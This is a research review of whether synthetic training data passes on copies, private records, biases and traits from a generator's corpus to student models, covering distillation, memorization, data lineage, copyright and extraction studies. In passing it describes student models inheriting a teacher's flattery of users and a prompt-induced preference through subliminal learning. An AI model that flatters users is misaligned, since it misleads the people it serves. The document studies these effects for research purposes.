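# Does Synthetic Training Data Carry Over Properties of Its Generator's Training Set?

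## From one model's training data to another's

Synthetic data is text, images, labels or records that a model produces and that developers then use for training. It is now standard in training large language models. Developers use it because good human-written text is running short, and because they hope to avoid the privacy and copyright problems that real records often bring. Whether synthetic data avoids those problems depends on the kind of problem. It also depends on what carries over from the old training data into the synthetic data, and then from the synthetic data into the new model.

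The term "synthetic data" has older and wider uses. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, lists simulations used as benchmarks, real observations blurred for privacy, data that mimic the statistics of a real dataset, and training data that someone simply invented. Text from a language model only superficially resembles the last kind, because the model learned to write from real text.

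The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic data for Arcee's language model Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of them were rewritten web text. The use of synthetic data also accumulates over generations of models. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies on earlier datasets, models and benchmarks, with some chains nine links long.

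### How developers make it

The simplest method is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats. When prompted for a textbook chapter, for example, it writes a new one. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains.

Rewriting starts from an existing document. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, FAQs and math problems, and released 486 billion tokens of the result. Making the generator larger than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) brought little or no benefit. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a related method, in which the developers generated new questions and answers from the training portions of many public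 datasets. With both methods, real material can enter the output directly from the source document as well as from what the generator learned earlier.

In other cases only part of the data is synthetic. A captioning model can describe real photographs, and a developer can then train an image generator on the photographs with their new captions. A labeling model attaches a judgment to real material. Niklaus and colleagues, for instance, chose their web pages using a classifier, built with the language model Llama 3 70B, that scored educational quality from 0 to 5. Any privacy problem in the photographs or pages remains, since they are still in the training data. It is less clear what the captions and scores carry over from the models that produced them.

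### Distillation, soft labels and base models

Distillation means training a student to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and developed it from earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had shown that a single small model can take over what a large group of models has learned. An ordinary label for a photograph is a single word, "BMW". A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities, in which "garbage truck" may get a tiny share and "carrot" a share many times tinier. Those small numbers record which things the teacher finds alike. To make them large enough to learn from, Hinton and colleagues divided the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

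$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. Training then adjusts the student's probabilities $p_i$ to reduce the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a teacher on images of handwritten digits and distilled it into a smaller network, using a distillation set with every 3 removed. The student misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of those errors occurred because its bias term for "3", a number that raises or lowers the chance of that answer for every image, was far too low. Once the researchers raised the bias to the value that worked best on the test itself, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher had assigned to other digits.

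Language models produce soft labels for every token, but many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal them, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. Developers then sample responses from the teacher and train the student to predict that text, token by token. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher only supplies guidance along the way. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that this appeals to developers because a student that makes a mistake gets guidance at that point, which a fixed answer from the teacher would not offer.

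Student models are seldom trained from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists six distilled models, each made by fine-tuning a Qwen or Llama model on the same 800,000 samples. All six therefore started with whatever their base models had already learned.

### The chain and its two steps

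All of these methods share one skeleton:

original corpus → generator → synthetic data → student

The original corpus is the data the developer used to train or fine-tune the generator. The first step runs from the original corpus, through the generator, to the synthetic data, and the second runs from the synthetic data to the student.

The first step can happen without the second, though people often argue about them as if they were one. Suppose a generator trained on hospital letters prints a real patient's phone number once in a million artificial letters. The number has then passed into the synthetic data, but a student trained on those letters may never be able to produce it. The digit experiment shows that a property can also reach the student without appearing in the synthetic images. Someone who looked through the distillation set would have found no image of a 3 and might have concluded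 that the student could not learn the digit, but the labels carried the information.

### Carry-over is a difference between two runs

When a generated paragraph matches a paragraph in the corpus, it is tempting to say that the one came from the other. That needs a comparison. Carry-over occurs when a property of the original corpus appears in the synthetic data or the student and would not have appeared had the corpus lacked it. For an item $x$ in the corpus $C$, and some measure $m$ of how strongly $x$ shows up in the student $S$:

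$$\text{carry-over}(x) = \mathbb{E}[m(S,x) \mid x \in C] - \mathbb{E}[m(S,x) \mid x \notin C]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated runs of the whole pipeline. Replacing $S$ with the synthetic data $D$ gives the expression for the first step alone.

This extends the single-model definition in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) to a pipeline. Zhang and colleagues measured how much better models predict a document when it was in their training set than when it was not. Because chance differences between two training runs are larger than the effect of one document, they trained 400 small language models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For every document, they then compared the models trained on it with those that were not. An old press report in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that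 models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly. An article about new stock options scored 0.04, because the same template recurred throughout the corpus and models could predict the article without training on it.

The stock-options article shows a problem with the definition. Removing one copy of a text that appears a hundred times changes little, even though the model may well have memorized it. The comparison corpus must exclude every copy and near-copy of the item, or the test will miss the texts that models are most likely to repeat.

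Resemblance can mislead without such a comparison, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how much for text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a language model, collected 50-token passages whose second half it completed word for word from the first, deleted those passages from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of the passages had near-duplicates that the exact-match deletion left in place, so the 40% was not all coincidence. With stricter filters that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some passages were simply predictable, such as sequences that count upward.

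Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, split a collection of celebrity photographs into non-overlapping sets and trained a diffusion model on each. With 100 or fewer images per set, the models reproduced their training images. With 100,000 per set, two models with no training images in common generated nearly the same face when given the same random noise, and that face no longer resembled images in either training set.

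Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) later found, in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, that the agreement depends on the fresh noise that the sampling procedure adds at each step. The average similarity between images was 0.91 with the same added noise and 0.02 with different noise. They saw close agreement even between two models trained on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures. However, *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that models trained on separate halves of the celebrity collection diverge when they start from an image with only a little noise in it, so the training sets do affect fine detail. The face result is also limited in what it can show about people, because the collection holds many photographs of the same celebrities, and two sets with no photograph in common can still include the same people.

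### A ceiling on what the student can learn

Information theory puts a bound on the second step. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $B$ reduces one's uncertainty about $A$. If the student depends on the original corpus only through the synthetic data, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(C;S) \le I(C;D)$$

In words, the student cannot hold more information about the corpus than the synthetic data does. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the inequality to explain why models that train on their own output tend to get worse, and the short proof they give works here too. One can split the information that $D$ and $S$ jointly hold about $C$ in two ways:

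$$I(C;D,S) = I(C;D) + I(C;S \mid D) = I(C;S) + I(C;D \mid S)$$

The term $I(C;S \mid D)$ is the information about the corpus that the student contains beyond what the synthetic data provides. It is zero if the synthetic data is the only path from the corpus to the student. In that case $I(C;S) = I(C;D) - I(C;D \mid S)$, and since $I(C;D \mid S)$ is never negative, $I(C;S) \le I(C;D)$.

This bound offers little of the reassurance that people sometimes take from it. It is an upper limit, and the limit is zero only if the synthetic data is statistically independent of the corpus. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026), which proves a parallel bound for statistical estimation, gives the example of a generator that outputs the same standard bell curve whatever sample it receives. A useful generator has learned something from its corpus, and its output reflects that. The limit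 is also very high compared with the size of the details people worry about. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to write down, and a synthetic dataset with billions of tokens has room for a great many of them. Experiments also indicate that private information can get through. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) reports tests on student models that learned only from stand-ins for private data. Almost none of the methods protected the private records better than a basic form of training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result.

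The inequality still leaves room for synthetic data to be useful, because it applies to information as measured for a learner with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a learner with limited computing power can gain usable structure from data that a computer has merely processed. This probably applies to unwanted content too. A generator that repeats an obscure fact in fifty phrasings adds no information about the corpus, but it may make the fact much easier for a student model to learn.

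The condition that the data be the only path often fails. Let $B$ be the student's base model. The bound then becomes

$$I(C;S) \le I(C;D) + I(C;B \mid D)$$

where the last term is what the base model holds about the corpus beyond the synthetic data. If the base model learned from the same web pages as the generator, that term can be large, and a student that recites a well-known web page may have brought it from home. Mixing in real text opens another path. In the standard set-up of Niklaus and colleagues, half of the student's tokens were original web text from the same collection that the generator was rewriting.

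Running the pipeline twice avoids much of this problem, provided both runs use the same base model and mixed-in text, because their contributions then cancel out. But if the base model has already learned the item perfectly, the synthetic data cannot add anything, and the comparison will show no carry-over even when the data is full of copies.

### Properties that the corpus did not supply

A student can also inherit things that were never in the generator's corpus. A developer may give the generator a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments on subliminal learning in which a prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, the teacher continues lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes comes to favor cats. The preference comes from the prompt, so removing every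 mention of cats from the teacher's corpus would leave its source in place.

Some developers do this on purpose. In context distillation, described in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their prompts, and training moves the effect of the longer prompt into the student's weights. Errors that a generator makes up are another case. Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of its model Claude 4 on web pages containing falsehoods that Claude 3 had invented, and that Claude 4 repeated them. Such cases are good evidence about the second step but weak evidence about the first. If a developer instead fine-tunes a trait into the generator, the fine-tuning data counts as part of the original corpus, and the trait can carry over from it.

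### What might carry over

The most obvious thing that might carry over is a copied example, as when a generator trained on a newspaper archive reproduces a paragraph from an article word for word. A fainter possibility is a trace of a record. For example, a clinic might release artificial patient files, none of which matches a particular patient's file, but from which an analyst can still tell that hers was in the training data. An identity carries over when a face in a synthetic photo collection is recognizable as a real man whose photos were in the training data, even if it doesn't closely match any of them.

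Bias is a property of the training set as a whole. If nearly all the nurses in the training pictures are women, the generator may draw nearly all nurses as women, and a student model that learns job titles from those drawings may mislabel a male nurse as a doctor. Behavioral traits, such as a tendency to flatter users, can also carry over. If a chatbot picks up flattery from its fine-tuning conversations and then writes solutions to algebra exercises, a student model trained on those solutions can begin to flatter its users too.

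The comparison run depends on the property being tested. For the newspaper paragraph, the patient's file or the man's face, it leaves out the item and everything close to it. Deleting one picture does nothing to a bias, so the comparison corpus for that test needs a different share of men among its nurses. For the flattering chatbot, the comparison run needs fine-tuning conversations without the flattery.

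## What it means to say that synthetic data has a clean lineage

A dataset's lineage is the chain of datasets and models from which someone made it. People who call the lineage of synthetic data clean mean that whatever was wrong with the original corpus, such as private letters or unlicensed books, stayed behind when the generator wrote something new. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

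1. No item in the synthetic data is an item from the original corpus.
2. What the generator does not copy does not carry over.
3. Filtering removes any exceptions.
4. So the student owes nothing to the corpus.

In extraction experiments, researchers have sampled generators and found training examples in the output, so we can't assume that no synthetic item is a copy. It is still unclear how often this happens and whether a student model then memorizes the copies.

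The claim that synthetic data has a clean lineage depends mostly on the assumption that nothing carries over without copying. Hinton's digit experiment is a mild counterexample, since the student model learned to recognize 3s from soft labels alone. Studies of individual records, real faces, biases and behavioral traits provide harder tests of the assumption.

Filtering can make synthetic data clean only in the sense that it contains no copies of the generator's training data. A filter needs a description of what to remove, and developers can describe a copied paragraph or a forbidden word fairly well. But if a property can pass to the student model without being copied, even a perfect filter for copies will miss it. The relevant studies are those in which developers removed every visible sign of a trait and then tested whether student models acquired it anyway.

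The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They concern the synthetic data, but the student's base model may have been trained on the same corpus. And "owes nothing" could mean several things.

### Four senses of "clean"

A dataset is clean by record if no tainted source (one that somebody objects to) appears anywhere in its history. It is clean by cause if removing the tainted source would not change the dataset, and clean by content if nobody can find any trace of the source in it. It is clean by law if using it infringes no rights and violates no license.

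Suppose a company trains a generator on a million recipes, 200 of which it took from a food blogger without asking, and generates 100,000 new ones. The new dataset is not clean by record, because her blog is in its history. If the company retrained the generator without her 200 recipes and got practically the same output, the dataset would be clean by cause with respect to her recipes. If a search found none of her sentences in it, it would also be clean by content. Her copyright covers her wording and photographs but not her method of making lasagna, so the new recipes probably don't infringe it. Whether the company was allowed to copy her pages to train the generator is a separate legal question.

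Now suppose that forty other sites had reposted her lasagna recipe word for word, and that it turns up in the synthetic data. Removing her blog would still change nothing, since the generator could learn the recipe from the reposts. The dataset passes the causal test but fails the content test, and it probably fails the legal test too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), a paper on mathematical guarantees against copying, cites an objection by the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

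A collection can include unlicensed text even if every document in it has the right license. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a large collection of openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1* and warn that government publications in the public domain may quote books that are still in copyright.

### Captions from a model trained on the web

The best-documented attempts to rely on clean lineage come from image generation. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues wanted to train an image generator using only pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which let anyone reuse a work on stated terms. They found about 70 million such pictures, but fewer than a third came with any text, and a generator that responds to prompts needs captions. They used BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures in words, to write all the captions. Their largest generator did about as well in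 human evaluations as a version of Stable Diffusion 2 they had trained on ordinary web pictures.

BLIP-2 was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions with unclear copyright status. Gokaslan and colleagues acknowledge this and give two reasons for thinking it acceptable. The first is that they "only ever have access to the captions", not to LAION's images. They call the method "telephoning", after the children's game, because a caption is a lossy compression of a picture. In their example, BLIP-2 describes a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears, and their generator, given that caption, draws a dog that doesn't look like Snoopy. The second reason is that even if BLIP-2 repeated a LAION caption word for word, the US Copyright Office often considers short phrases to have too little authorship for protection.

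The Snoopy example shows only that a caption loses most of the picture BLIP-2 is describing, and that picture already had a Creative Commons license. The doubt about lineage concerns the hundreds of millions of pictures and captions from which BLIP-2 learned to describe things. These might pass on habits of description, such as which objects get mentioned, which names go with which faces, or what job a woman in a white coat is assumed to have. Even a short caption can carry such habits, and the generator trained on tens of millions of captions. The paper's evidence on content is better. Prompted for Elsa from the film *Frozen*, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognizable Elsa and the paper's generator did not. But this evidence comes from a handful of prompts about famous characters, and it can't rule out subtler effects.

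In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) present PD12M, a dataset of 12.4 million images, all marked as public domain or released under a license that waives the owner's rights. They checked the images' web addresses against a registry of about two billion addresses whose owners had opted out of AI training and found no matches. Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) reported that Spawning, the company behind the dataset, saw the release as a first step toward an image model "with no IP concerns".

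Many of the pictures came with descriptions, but Meyer and colleagues replaced them with synthetic captions "to maximize both privacy and quality". They accept that a captioning model can memorize and repeat personal information, but argue that this must be rarer than personal information in the training data. That is plausible on average but may not hold for a particular item, because a generator can repeat one memorized phrase far more often than its corpus did.

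Meyer and colleagues also describe a problem they call style leakage. A captioner might describe an old seascape using the name of a living painter whose work looks similar. An image model trained on the caption would then produce that painter's style when someone typed the name, and people would wrongly conclude that the painter's work was in the training data. To reduce the risk, they removed the names of artists who were still alive after 1954, using a list from the image company Midjourney. In effect, they admit that something can carry over without a copy, because the image model picks up an association between a name and a look that the captioner learned elsewhere.

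The conclusion about the painter might not be so wrong. PD12M's captions came from Microsoft's model Florence-2, whose 126 million training images came from five collections, including LAION and Conceptual Captions, according to *Florence-2* (2023). The painter's pictures could easily be among them. Meyer and colleagues themselves list LAION and Conceptual Captions as containing copyrighted and opted-out images, and they cite an analysis that found 25.4% of the addresses in one edition of Conceptual Captions in the opt-out registry. PD12M's captions therefore lack the clean recorded lineage that its pictures appear to have.

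Kandpal and colleagues take the stricter view in the Common Pile, their eight-terabyte text collection. They "take a conservative stance and avoid synthetic content that was generated by an LLM" because nobody has yet established whether a developer may put any license they like on text from a language model trained on unlicensed data. They discuss this alongside license laundering, in which someone redistributes a work they don't own under a license they had no right to grant. Putting an open license on model-written text might turn out to be a form of license laundering, or it might be valid.

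Gokaslan and Cooper also co-wrote *The Common Pile v0.1*, and its different policy probably doesn't contradict their earlier one. They had already noted in *CommonCanvas* that the legal position is likely to differ for long generated text, and a page of prose can hold far more of someone's expression than a caption can. The strict policy still has an exception, because Kandpal and colleagues used the speech-recognition model Whisper to transcribe more than 1.1 million openly licensed videos. A transcript follows what the speaker said, so Whisper's own training data has much less room to influence the text, but applying the test by record consistently would still require asking what Whisper was trained on.

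### Switching off the parts that saw a source

To measure cleanliness by cause, researchers can in principle retrain the generator without a source and compare the output. Doing this for each of 50,000 pictures would take 50,000 extra training runs. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided these runs with a generator built from separable parts, which they call a diffusion ensemble.

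Each part is an ordinary diffusion model trained separately on its own selection of the data. At each step of making a picture, all the parts receive the same noisy image and predict how to clean it up, and the ensemble uses the average of their predictions. To see what the ensemble would have made without a certain artist's work, the researchers use a method they call ablation, in which they switch off every part that trained on that work and run the rest from the same starting noise.

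The researchers assign each data source to a different combination of parts. With four parts, source A could go to parts 1 and 2, source B to parts 1 and 3, and so on, for six sources in all. Switching off parts 1 and 2 removes every influence of A, but B is still present in part 3. Since no two sources share the same pair, removing one never fully removes another. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Most of the ensembles in the researchers' earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), had 22 parts, and there are 705,432 ways to choose 11 of them.

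For a generated picture $y$, let $y_{-i}$ be the picture the ensemble makes from the same noise without source $i$, and let $d$ be a measure of distance between pictures. Dai and Gifford define the counterfactual radius as

$$r(y) = \max_i \, d(y, y_{-i})$$

This is the largest change that removing any one source can cause. A small radius means that no single source made much difference.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. The fit was good when they compared images pixel by pixel ($R^2 = 0.85$) and looser when they used a model that compares images by meaning ($R^2 = 0.59$). The radius also shrank as the training set grew when they treated every photograph of one person, or every work by one artist, as a single source. They call this shrinkage attribution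 decay.

Two of their examples show that a generated image's resemblance to a training image is an unreliable sign of influence. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the training set was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin. Without Campin's work, the ensemble made a clearly different picture. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture closest to a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but removing everything by Jones left the picture nearly unchanged. In another test, with digits made only of black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same no matter which of 190 groups of training images the researchers removed.

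Applying this to ordinary generators calls for caution because averaging probably suppresses copying. A picture that half of the parts have memorized gets averaged with predictions from parts that never saw it. Dai and Gifford checked their result by training 1,282 conventional diffusion models on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and again the radius was smaller for the larger set. That supports the direction of the effect, but these sets are tiny compared with a billion web images. They also point out that commercial-scale models still occasionally reproduce a training image, at a rate of around one in a million. Whether attribution decays in language models is still an open question, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026).

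### From one source to all of them

If no single source matters, it is tempting to conclude that the sources together do not matter either. This doesn't follow. If a vote goes 600 to 400, the result is the same whichever one voter stays at home, but the voters still decided it. In symbols, let $f(C)$ be the output of a generator trained on corpus $C$. Then

$$f(C \setminus \{i\}) = f(C) \ \text{ for every } i \in C$$

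tells us nothing about what happens if we remove half of $C$, or every item of a certain kind.

Dai and Gifford do not draw this conclusion. They note that one can always attribute a generated picture to the training set as a whole, and in the 2024 paper they list the joint removal of several sources as something they did not study. In that paper's closest experiment, they treated each class of image (all the threes, say, or all the pullovers) as one source and removed it, both by ablation and by retraining. The generators then usually made fewer images of the missing class. The main exception was pullovers, which became slightly more common after retraining, probably because the classifier that counted them confused them with shirts and dresses.

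In another experiment, they divided the handwritten digits into 96 random groups and removed one whole group at a time, so the share removed stayed at about 1% while the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. The radius still shrank, even though each group had about 85 images at the largest size. This doesn't support the opposite view, because a random group has much the same mix of digits as the rest of the data. The remaining 99% can easily replace such a group, but it couldn't fully replace all the threes if those were removed.

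Their own explanation for attribution decay supports the same conclusion. They conjecture that the features that shape a generator's behavior are repeated throughout the training set, so any one part is dispensable. If so, a small radius may be a sign of strong collective influence, because each source is dispensable only when many others contain the same features. Measuring that influence requires removing whole groups of sources that share a property. *GUDA* describes a way to estimate the result with less computation, by briefly training the finished model further to imitate the effect of leaving out a style or category.

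A similar mistake is possible with outputs. A developer who builds a synthetic dataset takes millions of samples from the generator, and effects too small to notice in one sample can add up. Cohen proves a striking version of this. The proof concerns near access-freeness, a guarantee against copying that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed. It compares a generator $p$ with a "safe" generator that had no access to a copyrighted work $c$, and requires that for every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

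$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_c(y \mid x)$$

When $k$ is small, the generator is hardly more likely to produce $c$ than a model that never saw $c$. This is a form of cleanliness by cause that applies to each output separately.

Cohen shows that, however small $k$ is, some generators satisfy this condition and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set by asking enough questions. Suppose the safe generator answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, while the trained one answers prompt number $n$ with a coin weighted very slightly toward the $n$th bit of its training data. With $k = 0.01$, the correct bit comes up at most 50.35% of the time. One flip reveals almost nothing, but a little over 100,000 flips are enough to be 99% sure of a bit, so a user can recover all of them by repeating each prompt. Nobody builds a real generator like this, so the proof shows what the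 guarantee permits, not how ordinary models behave. It does establish that a dataset can depend heavily on the source even when each synthetic item is almost independent of it. Cohen proves that differential privacy gives a sounder guarantee, provided that copyrighted material does not recur across the corpus.

### When a model counts as a copy

Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay could matter in court. Cohen explains that to prove copying in the United States, a copyright owner must show that the defendant's work is substantially similar to the original and that the defendant had access to it. Dai and Gifford argue that if removing a painting from the training set changes nothing, this seems to refute access.

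The argument looks weak because access means a reasonable opportunity to see the original, and training on a painting provides that whether or not the painting made a difference. Training on it also answers the objection about copying from somewhere else. Dai himself acknowledged the oddity when he told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that for people who regard the training as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Grimmelmann, quoted by MIT, expects attribution to fail for the models people care about and courts to need other ways to assess copying.

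A model might also infringe without producing anything, if its weights count as a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report that a Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. US courts have not yet ruled on this. Lemley and Cooper think that under current law they will most likely adopt a functional test, under which a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define a broader notion, reconstruction, which means obtaining a near-exact copy from the model by any means. A work that only an elaborate attack could recover would probably not count as a copy under the functional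 test.

The test could give different results for a generator and a student trained on its synthetic data. A generator that readily reproduces a novel would contain a copy of it. The student would not contain a copy if nobody can easily extract the novel from it, even though the novel is in its lineage.

Searching for matching text does not settle the legal question either. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues for distinguishing between literal and non-literal reproduction, and between works with thin and thick copyright protection. A model can repeat a list of bare facts exactly without infringing copyright, but it can infringe by retelling a story too closely, even if it repeats none of the original sentences.

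Developers' right to train a generator on copyrighted works is also disputed. Lemley and Cooper cite two California rulings from 2025 that found such training to be fair use, and a Delaware ruling against a company that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's summaries. If the generator's training was lawful, a dataset can be legally clean even if it fails a test based on its recorded lineage.

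### Following the record upstream

Checking lineage by record requires only documents, but the documentation soon ends. Hong and colleagues found that synthetic data generation was among the most common links in how training data is made. In all but one of their 15 model families, some links led to closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. All but one family also had links to unnamed sources. The real chains are longer than the ones they traced, because they stopped whenever they reached a website, a commercial AI service or another foundation model.

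Their clearest case is OLMo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the restrictive Llama license. But OLMo's fine-tuning data included prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3, which had taken them from another dataset, Big-Math, after Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. Hong and colleagues call this a potential license violation. Whether the license terms still apply to a prompt that has passed through two other groups' datasets is a legal question, and the map can't show whether the prompts carried over anything from Llama's own training data.

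Records can be incomplete even inside one company. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited 113 synthetic recordings of Japanese care workers handing over to the next shift. Every recording had an identifier, a transcript and a checklist of facts. They still could not establish exactly what had produced each one, because the records gave the generator's general name but no dated version, and omitted the speech software and code used for each clip. Inspecting the recordings could not have settled the question either because, as they point out, two different sources can produce an identical item. They add that a complete record would show only a possible path of influence, and that proving influence takes an experiment.

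Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a company that trained on synthetic data to name in that summary the general-purpose models that generated it, if those models are on the market. For any other generator, including its own unreleased models, the company must provide information about the model. If it knows what the generator was trained on, this must include a general description of that data when rights holders need it or when leaving it out would get around the other disclosure duties.

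Without such a rule, a company could train a private generator on books it did not want to mention, train its public model on the generator's output, and report only synthetic data. The Commission therefore requires information about the generator as well. But if the generator is on the market, the company only has to name it, so an author who wants to know more has to find that generator's own summary and trace any earlier generators from there. The summaries don't list individual works, and the EU's AI Office does not check them work by work. California's law AB 2013 requires less. According to Hong and colleagues, it makes developers disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it.

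## Copies of training examples in generated data

Researchers who compared generated images and text with the generator's training data have found that copies make up anywhere from almost none to most of the output. Even a complete record of the training data would not show whether the generator will reproduce a particular photograph or paragraph.

### Why a diffusion model repeats an image

Training teaches a diffusion model to recognize noise. The developer takes a training image $x$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

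$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ runs from 1 (a clean image) down to almost 0 (pure noise). The model receives the mixture and predicts the noise in it, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Generation starts from pure noise, and each step removes a little of the noise the model predicts.

Nothing in this procedure rewards originality. Predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean image underneath, and with a finite training set the guess with the smallest average error is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

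$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{a_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

At high noise, many images have similar weights and the guess is blurry. As the noise falls, the best-fitting image gets nearly all the weight, and the process ends on that image. A model that did its training task perfectly would therefore generate only training images, and real models generate new images because they do the task imperfectly.

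The formula also accounts for the usual causes of copying. An image that occurs fifty times in the corpus has fifty terms in the sum, and so fifty times the weight. In a small dataset, fewer images share the weight. Longer training brings the model closer to the perfect predictor. If the generator takes text prompts, the average covers only the images that go with the prompt, so when a prompt is specific enough to fit only one image, the average is that image.

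Repeating images in the training data affects copying only when some images are repeated more than others. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that a dataset in which every image appears 1,000 times should yield the same model as one in which each appears once, given the same number of training updates. They also found that part of a caption can be enough to trigger a copy. When a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the pictures contained one particular sofa from the training data.

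Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain how a caption can have such a strong effect. At each step, most text-to-image generators make one guess with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference by a factor $g$. At the very first step the input is pure noise, so the guess without the prompt is close to the average of all the training images, $\mu$. If training has made the error on one caption and its image $x^*$ small enough, the guess with the prompt is already close to $x^*$. The combined guess is then roughly

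$$\mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$$

With $g = 7$, this guess lies in the same direction from the average as the training image, but seven times as far away. It shapes the picture that the next step starts from, so even the guess made without the prompt can begin to drift toward $x^*$. The proof assumes an ideal noise predictor, so it is better at explaining why copying happens than at predicting when a real model will copy.

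### The early searches

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the best-known search for copies. From 160 million of Stable Diffusion's training images, the researchers picked the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates, because they expected these to be copied most often. They used the captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures per caption, or 175 million in all. A model normally produces a different picture each time it starts from different noise, so the researchers suspected memorization when at least 10 of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical. They then compared those pictures with the training images.

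They counted a picture $a$ as a copy of a training image $b$ if

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(a_j-b_j)^2} \le 0.15$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and the distance runs from 0 to 1. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They found 94 images that met the definition. Looking through the top 1,000 candidates by eye added 13 near-copies (the paper gives the total as 109, though the two numbers add up to 107). More than half of the copies were photographs of a recognizable person.

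The definition counts a generated image as a copy only if it matches a specific training image. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a clearly recognizable image of him, but it didn't count because it matched no training photograph. Reproducing a person's identity without copying a photograph is also a problem in synthetic face datasets.

Google's image generator Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion did. Nasr and colleagues prompted Imagen with the captions of its 1,000 most repeated training images and recovered 23 of the images. They also tried the 500 most unusual images in its training set and recovered 3, each of which appeared in the set only once. The same approach recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set. Repetition is therefore a major cause of copying, but a model can also copy an image that appears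 only once in its training set.

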